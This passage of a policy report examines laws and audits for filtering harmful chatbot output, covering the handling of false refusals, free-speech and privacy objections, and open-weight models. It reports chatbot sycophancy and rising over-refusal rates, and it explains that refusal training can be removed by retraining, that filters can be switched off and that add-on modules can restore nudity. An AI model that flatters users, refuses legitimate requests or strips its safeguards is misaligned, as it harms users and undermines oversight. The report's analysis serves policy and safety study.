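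A separate pass mark for each risk would help, but only if the test had more questions on each one. A model that answered 10 out of 10 questions on a risk correctly could still plausibly fail a quarter of all questions of that kind.

If a provider judges the answers with the same classifier it uses as a filter, the software check will miss the same harmful answers as the filter. The human check guards against this.

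### Whether the mark applies to the model or the service

The 90% mark applies to "model-generated content", which the standard defines as the model's original output before any other processing. Under that definition, assessors have to judge the model's output before any filtering.

Suppose two services use the same model, which gives harmful answers to 10% of the questions in a test that leaves out the services' filters. Both services pass with the same score. One has a filter that catches 95% of harmful answers, so its users would see harmful answers to 0.5% of the questions. The other's filter catches 50%, so its users would see harmful answers to 5%. A third service with a worse model, which gives harmful answers to 20% of the questions, would fail, even if its filter caught 95% of them and its users saw only 1%.

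For the intellectual property check, the standard requires assessors to enter test questions through the service's interface. It contains no such instruction for the output test, which supports the narrower reading. Some doubt remains because the definition is in a note to the rules on training, and an assessor who typed the questions into the public chatbot would also be testing the filter.

A pass is therefore some evidence about a model's refusal training but probably none about its filter. A regulator could correct this by requiring one score with the filter off and another with it on. It would also have to enforce that requirement, and the translators at Georgetown think it is unclear how well the stricter parts of the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard can be enforced when Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models so quickly.

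### California's child safety audits

California's SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, requires an independent audit but sets no pass mark. It covers companion chatbots that allow users under 18. Eichen and Leong write in *Adam's Law* (2026) that its definition of a companion chatbot probably also includes some general-purpose chatbots, because it depends on what a chatbot can do rather than how the company markets it.

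The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires a first audit by 1 January 2029, or before release for chatbots launched later, and further audits every two years. An operator also needs an audit before a major change that its own risk assessment links to greater danger for children. Until 2032, operators with less than $500 million in revenue in the previous year are exempt, so a small companion app popular with teenagers could go without an audit for years.

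The auditor reports on whether the operator set up policies to comply with the law and followed them. The report must describe the safeguards, the internal controls, any serious departures from the law and the operator's tests of its safeguards. For example, the law requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging disordered eating in a child, so an auditor would look for those measures and the operator's test results. If the operator had tested its filter on 50 blunt requests and caught 48, the auditor could criticise the test but would have no legal minimum to compare it with.

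The auditor has a right to "all documentation reasonably necessary" for the work. The law does not mention access to the filter, its scores or a version of the model without safeguards. The operator can also require the auditor to read the documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Like anyone else, an auditor could still open an account and send test questions.

The operator keeps the auditor's full report. Within 30 business days it sends a summary to the state's Attorney General, and within 90 days it posts a shorter summary on its website, which is the only account of the findings that parents see. The Attorney General can obtain the full report only "for cause", and the operator may redact trade secrets and private information. The report then stays confidential, though the Attorney General can use it for enforcement.

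Earlier versions of the bill would have given outsiders more information. The table compares the final law with the draft of 25 June 2026, as described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

| | Draft of 25 June | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every year | Every two years, and before some major changes |
| Rules for audits | Attorney General writes them | No such duty; a separate law governs auditors |
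| What the Attorney General receives | Every full report | A summary; the full report for cause |
| Researchers | Could see reports in confidence and use anonymised data | No provision for access |
| The public | Yearly report by the Attorney General | Operator's own summary |

The biggest loss from the final law is probably the Attorney General's rules. Another legislative analysis, *SB 1119*, shows that the rules would have set procedures for assessing compliance and requirements for the reports. This might have made operators' results comparable. Under the final law, each auditor can choose a different method, and few people will see enough of the reports to notice the differences.

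Audits had support within the industry. In early 2026, OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure, the *Parents Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), that would also have required independent audits and sent the reports to the state. They dropped it after child safety groups objected to the measure and to bypassing the legislature.

### Yearly reports under SB 243

California's older law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires every operator to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year from 1 July 2027. The reports include the number of times the operator referred users to crisis services in the previous year and its protocols for dealing with suicidal thoughts. They contain no information that identifies users, and the office publishes data from them online.

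Referral counts are hard to interpret. If one operator reports 20,000 referrals and another 5,000, the first may have more users, more users in distress, a more sensitive classifier or more false alarms. Dividing by the number of users would remove only one of these explanations. The figures could still reveal a gross failure, such as almost no referrals from a popular chatbot.

### Who may audit

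California's governor signed AB 1405, a separate law on auditors, on 9 September 2026. It requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may conduct audits required to comply with state law. A companion law, SB 813, sets criteria for designating independent organisations that verify AI systems, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

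CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text of the law, which bars registered auditors from checking their own work or having interests that would compromise their independence. They may not assign to an audit anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. An auditor may not discuss a job with that company during the audit, but could accept one the day after the audit ends. An earlier version would have imposed a 12-month wait.

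The company being audited still chooses and pays the auditor. Under AB 1405, reasonable pay for an audit is not in itself a conflict of interest. Accounting firms work under the same arrangement, which gives them a reason not to upset a client who could hire someone else next time. A regulator could weaken that incentive by assigning the auditors.

The first audits under SB 1119 could also take place without detailed rules on auditor independence. The bill contains two versions of its audit rules. The version with its own independence requirements applies only if AB 1405 is not in force by 1 January 2027. The other version still requires an "independent third-party auditor" but relies on AB 1405, whose duties apply to registered auditors. Operators can complete their first audits in 2028, before anyone has to register. The version with its own independence requirements would also have made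 the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury, while AB 1405 requires only a signed statement that the auditor followed the law.

### The shortage of agreed methods

AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Few such standards exist for filters. Auditors have no established rules for which test set to use for self-harm, how many false alarms are acceptable, or whether a filter that stops a response after the second harmful sentence counts as having caught it. An accountant checking a company's revenue, by contrast, can rely on long-established rules for what counts as revenue.

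Industry groups opposed the law partly for this reason. A witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called it "premature" and warned that a register without clear standards would lead to questionable audits and distrust, Citizen Portal reports. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California would set up its own auditing system while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua. A supporter from the Transparency Coalition compared AI audits to audited financial statements, which he thought businesses could not operate without.

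The Chamber is right about the standards, but waiting might not produce them, since auditors develop methods partly by doing audits. In the meantime, AB 1405 includes two useful protections. Auditors must file a description of their procedures, which the state publishes, and every report must list what the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access. If an operator refused access to its filter, the auditor would have to record that in the report, which the public can't read.

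Illinois also passed a law in July 2026 that requires yearly independent audits of large developers of the most advanced models (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*).

### What evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI may see

Some outside evaluators get more access than California's law guarantees, but only because the companies agree. Their work mostly concerns severe dangers, such as AI that could automate AI research, rather than everyday harmful output.

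In June 2026, OpenAI gave the nonprofit evaluator METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's unedited reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. An auditor would need similar access to separate a filter's effect from the model's. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its published account that it did the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the account.

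METR reviewed part of an Anthropic report on risk. It saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tries to mark each conclusion that depends on material the public can't see. Auditors of filters could do the same so that readers can tell which findings they have to take on trust.

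A company can stop inviting evaluators, and OpenAI could have refused to approve METR's account. A legal right to examine the system and publish the findings would prevent companies from blocking either.

### Keeping logs and deleting conversations

An auditor checking a year of decisions needs records from that year, but users have good reason to want their conversations deleted. The June draft of SB 1119 required yearly audits and a risk assessment that used data from actual use. It also required operators, by default, to permanently delete a child's conversations within 48 hours. An auditor would therefore have found at most two days of conversations from most children.

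The final law drops the 48-hour rule. By default, a chatbot may not draw on a child's earlier conversations, but the operator can still store them. The operator must keep the relevant records for at least three years if it has acted on a credible and imminent threat of suicide or serious self-harm, or if it knows that a child died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. These records preserve evidence for families and courts, but they don't give an auditor a fair sample, because they include a child in danger whom the classifier missed only if the operator later learns of the harm.

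An operator can reduce the conflict by storing different data for different lengths of time. It can keep a log of times, categories, scores, thresholds and actions for years, without any of the conversation's text. Auditors can use this log to check whether the service acted on its own flags, but not whether the scores were right. To check the scores, reviewers could label a random sample of conversations, weighted towards high scores, before the operator deletes the text and keeps only the labels and scores.

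The auditor would then have to trust the labels unless it independently labeled part of each sample before the deletion deadline. That would mean working throughout the year instead of arriving once every two years. The alternative is for the operator to keep some conversations in full. If the diet chatbot's provider saved 1,000 of its 10 million responses each day and kept them for two years, it would hold about 730,000, including some to users who described an eating disorder.

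## Wrongly blocked content, privacy and free expression

Users suffer most of the harm when a filter blocks acceptable output or scans the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong, but many laws penalise the provider only for harmful output that gets through.

### Who loses acceptable answers

False alarms mainly affect people with a good reason to discuss a harmful subject. Someone recovering from anorexia may ask the diet chatbot how to start eating normally again. An abuse survivor may want help with a statement to the police, a novelist may need a kidnapper's letter for a story, and a researcher may paste in racist posts to classify them.

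A Texas law, House Bill 18, required social media companies to keep known minors from seeing content that promotes, glorifies or facilitates suicide, eating disorders, drug abuse and other harms. *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (Douglas, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion, describes some of those who sued over the law. One man posts about living with bipolar disorder, including how often it occurs together with disordered eating, and feared that teenagers would no longer see his posts. A 16-year-old wanted to share resources with friends who were struggling with self-harm. An advertising agency had worked on a campaign to teach young people the warning signs of sex trafficking.

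Filters may also wrongly block people who speak a dialect. If the people who label the training data don't know the dialect, they may mark friendly teasing as abuse, and the filter will learn their mistake. A filter trained mostly on American English might flag a Briton who says he could murder a curry, meaning he would like one. Speakers of less common languages may also depend on filters that block too much, as the smallest *SEA-Guard* filter did.

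An average rate doesn't show how unevenly these errors affect users. The chatbot in the earlier example wrongly stops about 5,000 of its 10 million responses a day. If 4,000 of those errors are among the 20,000 responses about recovering from an eating disorder, people asking about recovery lose one answer in five, while everyone else loses about one in 10,000. A provider should therefore publish its false alarms by subject and language as well as in total.

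### How much acceptable content filters block

Published flagging rates differ enormously, largely because researchers test different things. Anthropic's weapons filter flagged about 1 in 2,000 real exchanges, counting both correct and mistaken flags, while StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5% of harmless responses that resemble harmful ones. The first kind of test shows how often ordinary users could encounter a false alarm, and the second shows how well the filter distinguishes a warning from encouragement. A good version of the second test pairs questions that use nearly the same words, such as "How do I stop skipping meals?" and "How do I keep skipping meals?"

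Stricter safeguards can block more harmless requests. In SecureBio's tests of OpenAI's models, correct refusals rose by 16.7 percentage points between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and wrong refusals rose by 3.7 points. If a service received 1,000 harmless requests like those in the test for every harmful one, the change would cause about 220 more wrong refusals for each additional harmful request refused. That may be acceptable if the harmful request could help start a pandemic, but it would be excessive for diet advice.

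Minnesota has banned AI tools that undress identifiable people since 1 August 2026. According to *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026), xAI disabled that capability for users in the state and reported over 10% more moderation of their image-editing prompts. The figure doesn't show how many of the additional blocked edits were acceptable. xAI is also suing to overturn the law, so it has an interest in showing that the law is burdensome.

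### Why liability for misses alone leads to more blocking

Suppose each harmful answer that the diet chatbot lets through costs its provider $20 in expected damages, and each wrongly stopped answer costs $1 in lost business. The table uses the same 1,000 responses as the earlier threshold example. The last column instead assumes that a wrongly stopped answer costs $5, for instance because the law penalises it.

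| Threshold | Missed | Wrongly stopped | Cost at $1 per false alarm | Cost at $5 per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 95 | $155 | $535 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 30 | $230 | $350 |
| 0.8 | 22 | 6 | $446 | $470 |

At $1, the provider saves money by choosing the lowest threshold and stopping 95 good answers. At $5, the middle threshold is cheapest. In general, a provider gains by stopping any response whose chance of being harmful is greater than

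c ÷ (c + m)

where c is the cost of a false alarm and m the cost of a miss. That is about 5% in the first case and 20% in the second.

Actual penalties can be far higher. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports fines of $500,000 per violation. If every unlawful picture that got through led to such a fine, and each wrongly refused picture cost the provider $1, the provider would save money by refusing any picture with more than about a 1 in 500,000 chance of breaking the law. Most unlawful pictures that get through never lead to a fine, so the real incentive to refuse doubtful pictures is weaker than this.

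In the Texas case, a YouTube executive stated that YouTube could avoid the law's large penalties only by showing known minors nothing that mentions self-harm. The executive also said that YouTube "may" need to block too much, but Douglas found this too speculative to show that any particular user would lose content.

A legislature can counter the incentive to block too much by also requiring providers to answer legitimate questions. China's technical standard does this in a limited way by capping wrong refusals in its test. In the United States, such a requirement might create its own free-speech problem because it would force a company to produce text it doesn't want to produce.

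A right of appeal would help most with suspended accounts, where the user has time to wait and a lot to lose. For a single blocked answer, a review that takes two days is nearly useless. The service could instead offer a button that immediately sends the exchange to a more capable classifier. People seeking harmful output would press it too, so the second check would have to be accurate. Even rejected appeals would give the provider possible false alarms to examine.

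A third remedy is a safe harbour, which would protect a provider from liability for individual misses if it met a set standard. This would reduce the penalty for a miss without increasing the penalty for wrongful blocking. The safe harbour works only if the standard also limits false alarms.

### The free-expression objection

Under the First Amendment, the US government can't simply forbid people to write about suicide or eating disorders. Critics argue that a monitoring law can get much the same result indirectly, because a company threatened with fines under a vague standard will suppress whatever might lead to one. The company does this before anyone has read the text, without a judge's review, and often without an explanation to the user. A newspaper can print a disputed article and defend it in court, but a chatbot's provider has little reason to defend one answer among millions, and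 probably no employee has seen it.

A provider that uses a language model to detect encouragement to starve could make the same model detect criticism of a president by rewriting the policy in its instructions. China's rules already require providers to stop content that harms the nation's image. EFF, a digital rights group, warns that if chatbot output had no First Amendment protection, the US government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. FIRE (2025), a free-speech organisation, adds in a court brief that private litigants could use lawsuits to force developers to remove ideas the litigants dislike.

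Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) makes a more specific case against Minnesota's law. The law covers realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", which include the inner thigh, and applies even if that person consented. Kathryn Tewson, a legal commentator, points out that Grok would break the law by showing her in a bikini at her own request. xAI objects that the law has no exemption for art, medicine or political satire, and no safe harbour for providers that police misuse. Minnesota's top court upheld an earlier state law against sharing intimate images without consent, partly because that law contained such limits. Techdirt expects higher courts to strike down the new law, and fears that the public will then think the courts have approved nudifiers.

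### The reply that safety rules govern conduct

Minnesota responds that it regulates what a product can do, not what anyone says. The *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, cites rulings that treated decryption software and code for 3D-printed guns as functional, although both consist of written instructions. One of those rulings compared tools for breaking copyright locks to lock picks, which a state can ban without restricting anyone's reading, even if a burglar would use them to get at books.

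The state also argues in its memorandum that the law does not favor any viewpoint, since it treats a nude picture of a politician the same as one of a pop star. Some of the output is illegal anyway, including child abuse images and obscenity. xAI's rules already forbid users to digitally undress real people, so the state questions whether the company can claim to speak for users who want to do so.

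Punishing the user afterwards is often not enough. According to testimony quoted in the memorandum, one man made sexual images and videos of more than 80 women he knew. One of them missed two months of work and went into debt while she recovered and helped find the others. According to material submitted to the legislature, more than half of victims don't know who made the images, so they have nobody to sue except the company that provided the tool.

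This reply is convincing for nudifiers, which do one thing, but weaker for chatbots, because their whole function is to produce words and a rule against encouraging a child to starve depends on what those words mean. Such encouragement is often legal when a person publishes it, so the point about illegal content doesn't help. A state defending the rule would have to show that it protects children and that its wording doesn't restrict discussion of the subject.

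### What US courts have decided

Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. The best-known ruling came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports that Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. According to the law firm Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, she accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech but was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.’s output is speech" at that stage.

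The plaintiff argued that words are speech only if a person intends to communicate something by them. According to the National Constitution Center, she cited an old case about a talking cat, in which the judges joked that the cat could speak for itself but had no rights under the Constitution. EFF replies that developers and users make expressive choices that shape the output, and that users have a right to receive information. The second point is harder to dismiss, because a reader can have an interest in a text whether or not its writer has rights. An essay published by the think tank AEI argues that if the output is protected, most injury claims would probably fail unless the plaintiffs could meet the strict legal test for incitement to violence.

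Minnesota's AI nudification law remains in force, though no court has ruled on whether it is constitutional. Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend it on 4 September 2026. He found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*) and that xAI had weakened its case by waiting almost three months to sue. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later. xAI appealed, and Frank refused to suspend the law during the appeal (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*). Fortune (2026) notes that a court blocked California's law on election deepfakes, while Minnesota's had so far survived.

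The Texas case comes closest to a ruling on compulsory monitoring, although it concerns social media. The US District Court for the Western District of Texas found the filtering duty unconstitutional because it wasn't narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest, and also thought it too vague. In July 2026, the appeals court kept the duty blocked without deciding the constitutional questions. It held that the duty conflicts with Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what other people post. A chatbot provider may not get the same protection, since its own model writes the answers.

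Rulings on age checks and on product design for minors conflict:

- In 2025, the Supreme Court allowed age checks for pornography sites. Masnick and Gellis, in *Netchoice stories*, criticise that ruling and a June 2026 decision by another appeals court in favour of Ohio's social media law for minors.
- In December 2025, a judge blocked an Arkansas law against features that platforms know can have harmful effects, because it would prohibit too much protected speech (Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025)).
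- In March 2026, an appeals court found that the industry group NetChoice had not shown that it would probably defeat California's duty to estimate users' ages (Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026)).
- In June 2026, a judge blocked Nebraska's age checks and parental consent rules but let stand a dashboard on which parents can monitor a minor's messages (MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026)).
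- In August 2026, a judge refused to block California's limits on personalised feeds for minors, reasoning that such feeds mirror users' own interests and are not free speech (Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*).

The Arkansas ruling shows that a legislature that imposes a broad duty to prevent harm risks having the law blocked in court. The Nebraska ruling suggests that a judge may more readily accept a tool that informs parents than a rule that keeps teenagers out, although the tool may be worse for teenagers' privacy.

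### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs, debts and crimes they have witnessed. Under a monitoring duty, software examines all of it for signs of wrongdoing or distress, and a flag can lead to a stranger reading the conversation or to a visit from the police. Some users will stop asking about these subjects, and they may include people with nobody else to ask. A provider that has built a system to detect suicide risk can extend it to other subjects, and a government can order it to do so.

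Age checks also affect adults' privacy, because a service has to check adults to find out which users are children. If a tenth of its users are children, it has to check nine adults for every child it identifies. Thieves may steal the documents or face scans, which also link a real name to intimate questions. The man who posts about bipolar disorder argued in the Texas case that worries about privacy would keep people away from helpful content.

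Alerts to parents can be more intrusive than either. The June draft of California's SB 1119 required an alert within 12 hours if a linked account showed a substantial risk of a "covered harm". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that term included severe emotional harm, financial harm and discrimination, so an alert could have concerned much more than suicide. The draft also required the chatbot to tell children that a parent might hear about risks it detected. This warning is fair to the child, but it would give a teenager who is afraid of a parent good reason to say nothing.

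### Scanning with less intrusion

Supporters of monitoring can reply that an online chatbot already has to process every message to answer it. A filter that scores the same text and then discards the score reveals nothing new to anybody. The intrusion begins when the provider stores a flag, shows the conversation to an employee or reports it.

Checking messages without storing them can stop a harmful answer, but it can't detect that a user has grown more desperate over several weeks. The provider could store a weekly count of each user's flags instead of the conversations. This would reveal much less, but a count of self-harm flags attached to a name is still sensitive health information.

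Narrow categories also protect privacy, because a filter that flags only weapons instructions or threats to life will expose far fewer conversations to reviewers than one that flags anything harmful. A law could let providers scan for many kinds of harm to stop a response, but allow human review or reporting for only a few.

Scanning can also run on the user's device. A filter with 0.3 billion parameters, the size of the smallest StreamGuard model, needs about 300 megabytes if each parameter takes one byte, which fits on a modern phone. On-device scanning protects privacy mainly when the chatbot also runs on the phone, because otherwise the messages go to the provider's computers anyway. A filter on the device is also easier to disable, and if it sends nothing back, the provider can't count the harmful outputs it misses.

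### Targeted safeguards or broader duties

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, accepts that recent child suicides and violence show a need for regulation, but thinks most proposals copy failed rules for social media. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and warns that a patchwork of state laws would be hard to comply with and would protect few children.

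ITIF's main proposal is a child flag. A parent would mark a phone or tablet as a child's once, and the operating system would pass that signal to apps and websites. Those with age-restricted content would have to check for the signal and block the child from that content. Adults would not have to show documents, and chatbots would collect no additional personal data. Ambrose also recommends better parental controls, clear legal definitions, rules for conversations in which a child mentions suicide, and more research. She advises against age checks for everyone, content restrictions, compulsory time limits and bans for minors. She also advises against blaming sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users.

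The plan protects privacy well, and parents can adapt it to what they know about their child. But it works only if a parent sets the flag, and children with absent or abusive parents may need protection most. It also does nothing for adults in danger.

Supporters of California's SB 1119, such as Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition, want providers to protect children by default. The Assembly committee's analysis gives several reasons. About half of teenagers use companion chatbots, and 11% do so daily. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general listed parents' reports of chatbots that encouraged eating disorders, had sexual conversations with children and told them to keep secrets from their parents. Parental controls are a weak defence when a chatbot teaches a child to deceive the parent, and one reportedly told a child to stop taking prescribed psychiatric medication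 and how to hide it.

The analysis also shows that companies often acted late. Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18 only after several lawsuits, and OpenAI announced its parental controls after the Raine family sued. The analysis cites a study of sycophancy in which chatbots endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. A single conversation with a flattering chatbot made participants less willing to repair a quarrel. If that finding holds, sycophancy is a design fault that a law can reasonably address. Industry groups reply that the bill's duties are too prescriptive and would burden start-ups most.

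The same argument for default protection applies to New York's S9051B. Laws that list what a chatbot must not do to a child also partly address the complaint about vagueness. A rule against encouraging a child to hide an eating disorder still allows the chatbot to discuss eating disorders, whereas a ban on harmful content about them might not.

The two camps agree on some measures, including parental controls and a response to suicidal children. ITIF's device flag could show a service which users are children without identifying anyone, and the service could then owe those children the specific duties in the state laws. Children without a flag would still need basic protection, so the rules on suicide and self-harm should apply to every user.

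## Models that anyone can download

A duty to monitor output depends on someone other than the user controlling the computer that runs the model. OpenAI, for example, controls the computers that run ChatGPT. But anyone can download the numerical parameters of an open-weight model, so the user may be running it on their own laptop.

### Why the duty fits badly

Suppose the company behind the diet chatbot publishes its model. Its 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 16 gigabytes, which a good home computer can handle. The computer can then answer the user's questions without sending any messages over the internet.

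The company may also publish a filter, but this is separate software that the user can leave switched off. Refusal training comes with the file because it is part of the parameters, but the user can change those too.

| Part of the mechanism | Hosted service | Model on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and threshold | Provider chooses both | User chooses both |
| Stopping a response | Provider can cut it off | Only the user's own software can |
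| Log | On the provider's computers | On the user's computer, if anywhere |
| Correcting a fault | Provider changes the service for everyone | Developer publishes a new version, and old copies keep working |
| Audit | Auditor can test the filter and examine traffic | Auditor can test the published files but sees no traffic |

Several of the legal duties don't make sense for a developer whose model runs on other people's computers. China's 2023 Measures require a provider to stop illegal content once it discovers it, but a developer that never sees the output will discover it only if somebody complains. California's SB 243 requires referrals to a crisis service, which the developer can't make if it never receives the user's messages. The developer also can't estimate how much harmful output gets through, because it has no traffic to sample.

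Many people use open-weight models through a website or app run by a company that has downloaded the model. That company can monitor the output just as OpenAI can. The duty to monitor depends on who runs the model, not on whether its parameters are public.

### Safeguards inside the weights

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold some of its knowledge but doesn't remove that knowledge. Further training can undo the refusals and make the knowledge available again. A developer can instead remove dangerous texts from the training data, so that the model never acquires the knowledge.

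*Deep Ignorance* (2025) compared the two approaches in language models, using knowledge relevant to biological threats. Filtering the data made models more than ten times as resistant to tampering as the best methods that developers apply after training. Restoring the knowledge requires good training material, and collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert work.

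A tenfold improvement may still not amount to much, because the starting point was low. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that researchers have long struggled to build safeguards that survive later changes to a model. The cost would deter most individuals, but not a well-funded group. A filtered model can also still use dangerous information in a document that somebody gives it. The paper found that data filtering and later safety training complement each other, so a developer has good reason to use both.

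Filtering training data works best for subjects that few ordinary texts cover. Instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous are rare, and a model can be useful without them. But a model needs only everyday words and a little knowledge of food to encourage someone to skip meals, and a developer could not filter those out and still have a diet chatbot.

Nudity is somewhere in between. A developer can remove nude pictures from an image model's training data, but someone else can teach the model about nudity later with an add-on module. A common type, called a LoRA, leaves the original parameters alone and adds a small correction to them. If one layer has a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, or about 16.8 million, a typical module replaces the full correction with two narrow grids:

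2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 parameters

That is less than 1% of the original. One person can therefore do the training and share the result as a small file that thousands of others can add to their own copies of the model.

China already regulates training data. Under the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard GB/T 45654-2025, service providers are to filter all of it and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". Assessors then manually check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They also use software to check at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

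These rules bind services, but they also affect open models when a company publishes the same model that runs its public chatbot. They are too loose to prevent a model from learning about a forbidden subject. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, a 98% pass mark could leave 200 billion tokens of forbidden text if the items were of similar length. Removing one dangerous subject would require a separate, much stricter test for it.

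### Duties on whoever offers the model as a service

A company that runs an open model for others can meet every requirement of the duty. It can choose from several downloadable filters, including Qwen3Guard. It also has access to the model's internal activity, so it can add a probe that needs little computation, like Anthropic's.

SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, a closed model, showed that a filter can make up for weak refusal training. A host could also use a filter to protect users of an open model, even if somebody had removed the model's refusals before the host downloaded it.

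China's standard also puts the duty on the host. It defines a service provider as an organisation or individual that provides generative AI through "interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc.", and makes no exception for a company that uses somebody else's model.

The main difficulty is enforcing the law against hosts that ignore it, because an agency has to find a host before it can fine it. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), the ten leading nudifier sites drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October. When the EU ban took effect, only one of them, a site governed by Estonian law, appeared to be gone. The AI Office of Ireland, which coordinates enforcement in the country where Meta and Google have their European headquarters, is only five months old.

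### Duties on model libraries, app stores and payment firms

An agency that can't reach the host can try the companies the host depends on, some of which also distribute models. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a July 2026 investigation of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and tools. The watchdog AI Forensics found that 7 of 9 top image tools on the site would undress a woman in response to a plain request, and that only 3% had any moderation. The 3% must refer to a larger group, since one tool out of nine would be 11%.

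If a tool runs on the site's own computers, the site can check requests and pictures like any other host. If users download the tool, the site can only decide whether to list it. It can remove modules made to undress people, which is easier when the description advertises that purpose. Removal doesn't affect copies people already have, but it makes new copies harder to find.

A study of politicians shows that much of the problem lies outside the big platforms. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Eight women appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. For 22 members, the researchers found "gateway" pages, which showed the politician's biography or portrait next to a link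 to a tool for making such images.

They conclude that most of the harm is on small sites, often based outside the EU, while the EU's strictest platform duties apply only to the largest platforms. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* similarly argues that the EU's Digital Services Act can work when a large platform builds in an AI tool, as X did with Grok, but is little use against a separate nudifier app that falls outside the Act's scope.

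Shultz and colleagues want the EU rules to cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models. They also want app stores, payment firms, website hosts and domain registrars to be required to check whom they serve, and to be liable if they fail to prevent abuse. Search engines would have to remove every result for a domain that the authorities have seized. At present, search results can remain after the sites are gone, and the researchers found such results for 26 members of Parliament.

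The European Commission says app stores are often the main way users reach nudifier apps, so asking Apple and Google what they do about them is a sensible first step. Payment firms could affect sites that sell pictures, but not people who share modules for free. Nobody has yet shown how much such duties would reduce the number of images. AI Forensics measured how easily people could get the tools, and Shultz and colleagues measured how many politicians were affected, but neither compared the situation before and after a host or payment firm changed its rules.

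### Release in stages

A developer can also delay publication. It might first offer the model through its own website with a filter, then give the parameters to selected researchers, and publish them only if neither stage reveals a serious problem. The EU's Code of Practice for the most capable models lists staged release as a suitable measure. OpenAI released GPT-2 in a similar way in 2019, publishing the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November.

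A hosted trial lets the developer examine real traffic, which it cannot do once people run the model on their own computers. But the trial may be too short to reveal rare misuse. If one conversation in a million involves a particular kind of misuse, a trial of a million conversations has a 37% chance of containing no example. The trial also tests only the developer's version of the model, and much of the danger comes from versions that other people have altered. The developer would learn more about those by paying testers to alter the model before publication.

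The evidence for staged release is weaker than for data filtering. A trial with little misuse might mean that the model is safe, or that people with bad intentions avoided a monitored service. One clear advantage of staged release is that the developer can still decide not to publish the model, which it couldn't recall afterward.

### How EU law treats open models

The AI Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences from most of its rules. But Alexandersson (2026) points out in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* that the exemption doesn't apply to the practices that Article 5 prohibits. Publishing a nudifier under a free licence therefore doesn't make it legal.

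It is less clear whether the ban covers a developer that publishes only a model's parameters. The ban applies to AI "systems", and the Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. Alexandersson thinks the ban can cover a person who builds a finished system for making the banned images, but that it doesn't obviously cover someone who distributes only the parameters. Someone who retrains an open image model such as Stable Diffusion or Flux to undress people, or makes an add-on module for that purpose, is in a much weaker legal position than the original model's developer.

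If a court did treat published parameters as a system, much would depend on the exclusion for results that need "significant technical modification", in the wording Jarovsky quotes. Retraining falls under it, but switching off a separate filter takes one line of code, so a developer probably couldn't rely on that filter as its safeguard. Add-on modules are harder to classify, because making one takes skill but installing one may take a single click. A developer could be liable for a module it has never heard of if the installer's effort counts, whereas the exclusion would cover even a widely used module if the maker's effort counts.

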